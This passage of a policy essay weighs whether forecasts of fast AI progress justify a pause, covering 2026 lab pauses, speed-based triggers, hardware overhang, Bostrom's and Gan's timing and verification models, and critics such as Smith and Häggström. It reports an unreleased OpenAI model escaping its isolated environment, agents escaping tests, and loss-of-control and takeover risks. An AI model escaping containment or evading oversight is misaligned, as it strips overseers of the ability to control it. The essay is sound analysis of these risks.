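| OpenAI, November 2026 | Development past a threshold | Until safeguards are adequate | Developers, through shared standards | Reaching the threshold | Proof of safeguards |

### Triggers based on measured speed

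Another approach is to act when AI progress speeds up by a stated amount. Anthropic's safety policy already calls for extra precautions if the pace doubles, though not necessarily a pause. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Semafor reported that a new version of the policy, from February, had dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since written that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead.

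The doubling METR found would put Anthropic right at the threshold if the company counts total speed. AI's own contribution, about 1.7-fold, would fall short if the company counts only that. Under either reading, the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

When a threshold is meant as an early warning, "possibly crossed" seems a good enough reason to take the extra precautions, because measurements of speed lag behind events. Suppose progress doubles in speed on 1 January and a company tracks its average speed over the previous 12 months. In July the average is only 1.5 times the old rate. It doesn't reach twice the old rate until the end of December, when the company has already made two years' worth of progress at that old rate.

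Such a trigger can also go off after a one-time doubling in speed, when no explosion is coming. If the only consequence is better security and closer monitoring, a false alarm does little harm. A compulsory halt would need stronger evidence that the speed was still rising. Someone outside the company would also need to see the data, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had relied on from the public version of its assessment.

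### What companies actually stopped

OpenAI was the first to pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant for products and lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run but restarted it on 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

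In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It seems to have resumed at least some of this, because Epoch AI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, though that model's main training may have finished before the pause. OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage the pause caused as a reason for common standards.

Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Both measures were still in force in early December.

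The delay is partial. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. At the pace METR measured, about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a six-week delay would reduce progress by at most 3.3 points. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because he puts the American lead over Chinese models at only six to 12 months.

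Some interruptions in 2026 were involuntary. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in the model. The US government can therefore already keep finished models from customers, but these measures didn't stop companies from training new ones.

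Google has shown less sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, its executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### Who objects, and why

In September, President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto Romero, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This objection also rests on a forecast. A lead of a few months matters most if AI can turn it into a decisive advantage, which is one of the dangers that Chan and colleagues expect from an intelligence explosion. If progress is gradual and rivals catch up within a year, there is less to gain by refusing to slow down.

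Trump has accepted some outside supervision. Amodei says the voluntary accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in late September supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. The United States has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

China's leaders object that the slowdown is a way to hold their country back. Romero reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times accused Washington of trying to preserve its dominance. Amodei's plan gives them some grounds for this. He wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to keep advanced chips out of the country and keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

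Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has thought at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. Chan and colleagues share part of this concern but see it as a reason to design regulators' powers carefully.

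Others doubt that Anthropic means to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American after the June statement that he didn't think the statement was a genuine call and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against that view, though Anthropic announced the delay only after the training had been due to begin.

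Amodei opposes a complete stop. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would support one, he and Häggström disagree mainly about whether a worldwide stop is possible. Otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build these systems safely.

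## Does a forecast of fast gains strengthen the case for a pause?

Responding late is more dangerous if AI improves quickly, so a forecast of fast gains strengthens the case for being able to pause. It is a weaker argument for pausing now, because a pause has drawbacks too, and some of them also grow as progress speeds up.

### Reaction time

The simplest argument from speed has five steps.

1. AI progress may soon run at s times its former pace.
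2. Companies and governments need about six months to recognise a new danger, agree on a response and carry it out.
3. In those six months, AI advances as far as it used to in s half-years.
4. Some of the damage an advanced AI could do would be irreversible.
5. People should therefore act before the danger is plain, especially if s is large.

If AI progresses at twice the old pace, then during a six-month delay in responding it advances as much as it used to in a year. At ten times the old pace, it advances as much as it used to in five years, which is longer than the time between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. The delay is worse if progress is still speeding up. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles again during the six months, AI makes about 1.4 years of progress at the old pace before anyone responds.

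The second step is the easiest to change. A government that already had the legal powers and the inspectors might respond in 18 days. Even at ten times the former pace, AI would advance in that time by only what used to take half a year. So fast gains mainly strengthen the case for preparation. They support a pause if nobody can shorten the response enough, which is likely for any measure that needs a new law or treaty, or if the danger is already here. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes close to saying the danger is here in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Christiano, according to Mowshowitz, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

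Acting early also means sometimes acting on a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of acting in time if it is, and C the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. An early pause is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B is 20 times C, a probability of 5% is enough. A forecast of fast gains raises B, because a late response would do worse, and it may raise p. But it also raises C. If progress is ten times faster than before, a needless six-month pause delays as much progress as used to take five years, including any medicines that would have come from it. The two effects don't simply cancel, because people can make up for postponed research later, but not for an irreversible loss of control.

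Besides the lost research, a false alarm can make people less willing to pause later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Warnings can have a similar effect if everyone ignores them and no catastrophe follows.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a conditional rule to limit these drawbacks. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that governments that don't prepare may face a political backlash and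 respond with poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### What happens when the pause ends

Opponents of a pause often reply that it would only create problems for later. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are banned from training large models, the companies will have an overhang of unused hardware and ideas when the ban ends. Capabilities could then jump, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

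Suppose hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. A two-year ban on large training runs alone leaves room for a jump in effective compute of:

(2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56-fold

If the ban also stops research on algorithms, only the hardware accumulates, and the jump is 2.5² ≈ 6-fold.

Effective compute would also have grown 56-fold in two years without any ban, so the narrow ban doesn't make AI more advanced at the end of the period than it would have been. Its danger is that the whole gain arrives at once. The broad ban leads to a smaller jump, which still leaves AI behind by the ninefold gain in algorithms that would have happened without a ban. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. On that estimate, the jump after the narrow ban adds roughly 26 points, which equals just under two years of progress at the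 recent pace, and the jump after the broad ban adds roughly 12 points, or about ten months of progress.

The example probably overstates the jump. Companies that can't train large models have less reason to buy chips, although customer demand would support some of the growth. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, so algorithms might improve less than threefold a year under a ban. A company also can't use its whole overhang on the first day, because a large training run takes months. A regulator could slow the jump further by letting effective compute rise no more than fourfold at a time. The 56-fold jump would then take three steps, with a round of testing after each.

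In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows that the extra hardware that accumulates during a pause can even make the restart safer. In his model, compute doubles every six months, and a company normally uses half of it to make models more capable. After a one-year pause, the company can follow its original development path, a year late, with only an eighth of its compute, and use the rest for safety research or serving customers. The extra hardware is dangerous only if the company uses all of it to go faster, so the rules for ending a pause matter as much as the rules during it.

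Faster software progress makes the overhang problem worse. If AI helped algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, a two-year ban on large training runs would leave room for a jump of about 500-fold. Faster progress would also weaken permanent limits on compute. A law might cap training runs at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model needs today. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a company could build that model within the cap after about two years, compared with one year if they improved ninefold.

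Companies may also stop depending on ever larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that laws that assume a link between pretraining scale and a model's abilities will lose their effect if progress continues by other routes, such as reasoning models. Meanwhile, the risk from those routes would be rising.

Someone who expects a software-driven explosion should therefore want a pause that covers algorithmic research, or doubt that a pause is worth having. Such a pause is harder to enforce, because AI agents doing research and AI agents serving customers run on the same chips. The first of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their compute for inference, meaning running existing models for customers, which would leave none for experiments. People could still think of new methods, but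 they would have trouble testing them.

### Pause now or later?

If companies and governments will tolerate only a limited delay, they have to decide when to use it. Bostrom argues for developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

He starts with a comparison that ignores timing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

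(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

A high tolerable risk doesn't mean that people should accept it immediately, because waiting may lower it. If the initial risk is p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's best delay is:

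t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 2.5% in his model, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, about 0.07%. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Cut in risk per year of waiting | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
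| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety research is moderately productive. More people die during a delay, with little gain in safety if the research is almost useless, and a short delay is enough if it is very productive. The formula doesn't include the speed of capability progress, so a forecast of fast gains changes the answer only indirectly, for example by implying less time to reduce the risk before AGI arrives or better AI assistants for safety researchers.

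Bostrom's preference for a late pause comes from a second model, in which the productivity of safety research changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the work. He supposes that this brings weeks or months of very rapid progress in safety research, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his cases, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is best to speed up the earlier period to reach the productive one sooner. Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 445* is that Bostrom thinks a pause might make sense at the very end but is risky.

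Evidence that models can already help with interpretability and alignment research supports part of Bostrom's argument, since a pause in 2023 would have given researchers much weaker assistants than they have now. But this evidence doesn't show that safety research will speed up most once AGI exists, and Bostrom assumes the lengths of his phases.

The plan also works only if people can recognise the right moment and stop there. In the scenario Gan uses, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, but takes 15 months to get halfway. He puts three quarters of the total danger in the last three months. If a government needed six months to respond and waited for those three months to begin, it would act only after they were over. The faster the expected takeoff, the more a late pause depends on rules and powers that already exist.

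Bostrom's models also place the danger at launch, so they leave out harm that an AI does before anyone decides to release it, as in the Hugging Face attack. Gan allows for such harm by separating the danger that builds up each month a model of a given ability is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a more capable model. A pause stops only the second kind, so people remain exposed to the first, and they are more exposed if the pause comes late, when a very capable model is already running.

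Early safety research has another advantage in Gan's model: its findings protect every later system. Late research may be more productive, but it can't prevent an accident that has already happened. The best timing depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his example, keeping the danger below about 1% a month requires at least 17 months of safety research with all of a company's compute, at the productivity he assumes. The company has 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take 34 months, and no rule could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

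### Whose lives count?

Bostrom considers only people alive today. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out all future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish in earlier work. Counting them could easily reverse the result, because if extinction would also prevent the lives of trillions of future people, even a small reduction in risk could justify decades of delay. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work pointed this way. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse that perspective too, but set it aside because the text was already long.

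*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the argument that delay lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, and that this benefits future generations so much that the suffering and early deaths of living people count for almost nothing in comparison. The post argues that utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total welfare, supports this reasoning less straightforwardly than its advocates assume.

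*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Damon Binder published in 2021, takes an intermediate position. It weighs the risk of launching AI against the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, which is far below Bostrom's 97%. He also worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept larger risks than would be good for humanity.

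Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts healthy years of life and largely ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030. Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong similarly argued that people want the world to continue and want to live in one they understand. One reply was that a theory can be worth working out even if it captures only part of what matters. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a government can't use the 97% figure to decide what risk to accept if the theory behind it is incomplete. Bostrom agrees that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

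These objections don't refute his more modest point that delay also harms people, so an argument for a pause should say what the extra time will achieve. In his first model, if the risk starts at 20%, a six-month pause makes up for the harm of delay if it lowers the risk to about 19%. Many supporters of a pause would think that reduction easy to achieve.

### What a lead allows

A company or country that is ahead can pause by itself until its rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically, so it is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. But it can't last longer than the lead, which he thinks is currently a few months.

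A lead may last longer than it looks, because followers learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country that is six months behind and gets part of its progress from its own research and part from copying. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower slows down. If u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the start, and the follower was keeping pace until then, the leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead by a factor of:

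(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, a six-month lead allows a pause of 12 months. The same lead allows about eight months if copying supplies half of the progress, and six months if the follower does everything itself.

The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. Gan took his 12 months from that estimate and calculated, rather than measured, the share of copying that would make both figures true. So 12 months is still a judgement, and a follower that was copying less than people think would catch up sooner.

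The result depends heavily on computing power. In the same model, a follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important input to frontier AI and that democracies should protect their lead in it over China. On Gan's figures, that lead would let American companies pause on their own for longer before China caught up. It could also make China less willing to join an agreement that froze its disadvantage.

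If both countries pause, the leader doesn't have to worry about losing its lead, and the pause can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80% probability of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause reduces this to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. A 24-month joint pause reduces it to 7%.

These low figures depend on the strong assumption that whichever country reaches the top level first also ends the danger from the other country's AI. When Gan drops this assumption and lets the follower continue to the top level with its weaker safety practices, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. In that version, the pause achieves almost nothing unless the follower also becomes more careful. All these numbers come from a scenario with assumed risks, so they are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting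 what a pause would do.

### What verification adds

Each country in a joint pause could gain by cheating, so the agreement holds only if the other side would probably find out in time to restart its own programme. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, relies on declared computing power, inspectors who count chips, audited data centres and transparent research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart five years later.

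Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, cheating stops being worthwhile once there is a 32% chance of discovery before the follower catches up. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would be willing to pay for. Rules strict enough to deter a rival that weighs costs and benefits may therefore not reassure a country that is afraid of being cheated.

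The agreement also gets weaker with time, because chips keep accumulating during the pause and a country that cheats could overtake the other sooner. The catch-up time in Gan's model falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. With his baseline costs, cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, still well short of the five years in Plan A. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove this problem, along with most of the hardware overhang.

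Verification matters less if people only want moderate confidence. *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* argues that a company's concrete and detailed promise to stop could make an outsider 75% sure that the company would keep it, though 95% would be much harder. The commenter points out that scientists have restricted their own research before without widespread deception, for example after the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. That much confidence may be enough for a pause of a few months between companies in one country, but it is unlikely to satisfy a government that thinks a hidden programme could produce superintelligence.

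A forecast of fast gains gives each side a stronger reason to want an agreement but also a stronger incentive to break it. According to Axios, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Bostrom says that even campaigning for a pause could intensify the race by drawing attention to the stakes, and that a pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military.

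### Smith's doubt

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that policy should depend on this debate. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that slowing down can't prevent an explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of progress would move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would stop it, and he doesn't believe governments could achieve one. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins, so that the superintelligent AI, not people, would decide what it was aligned to.

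A slowdown adds the least time when the danger is closest, so a forecast of fast gains strengthens the case for a full stop over a gentler measure. Smith, however, considers a full stop impossible.

But Smith is too quick to dismiss a delay of two to five years. On Bostrom's figures, if safety research could halve the risk each year, a delay of about two and a half years would reduce it from 20% to just over 3%. If research could cut the risk by only 1% a year, the same delay would barely reduce it. Smith in effect assumes the second case. He may be right, but his argument then depends on a claim about safety research rather than on the length of the delay.

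Smith's other point is stronger. AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving a famous mathematical problem in about three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He expects ordinary progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In his introduction to an essay by Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to run away, Smith wrote that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. If he is right, the absence of an explosion would only give people longer to prepare.

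That extra time still matters for policy, because steady progress gives governments a chance to react to accidents, change bad rules and learn from intermediate systems. An explosion might not, in which case they would have to make their most important decisions in advance. The debate therefore affects how much can be left until later, though it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### If progress is slow

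A slow forecast weakens the argument from reaction time. If AI keeps improving at the old pace, regulators who take six months to respond fall behind by only six months of ordinary progress, and they can wait for better evidence before doing anything expensive. A slow forecast also strengthens Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter, that a pause can come too early to be useful.

A forecast of slow progress can make a longer delay more attractive later on. If AGI is decades away, medicine may improve a great deal before it arrives, and Bostrom finds that waiting does less harm if fewer people die in the meantime. He suggests, for example, that if people knew the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer AGI. But a long pause has more time to become a permanent ban, which he regards as one way a pause could go wrong.

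Some reasons to restrict AI don't depend on how fast it improves. Smith says in Noahpinion's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that there is a substantial chance AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He notes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature, and that some people would want to release them. One sufficiently capable model would be enough if such a person could use it, even if no better model followed. But a pause in training is a poor remedy for that danger, because it leaves existing models in use. Controls on who can use those models and who can order synthetic DNA would address the danger more directly.

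Better isolation and monitoring would also help with agents that escape from tests, whatever the pace of progress. A company that can't contain its present models has a reason to delay the next one, however soon it expects superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work whether progress is fast or slow. It must not assume more time than a fast takeoff would allow, and it needs a fallback in case superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027.

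Häggström's demand for consent also applies whenever superintelligence is expected. He thinks nobody should build it without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much. There is time to ask people if superintelligence is due in 2050, but only a pause would provide that time if it could arrive next year.
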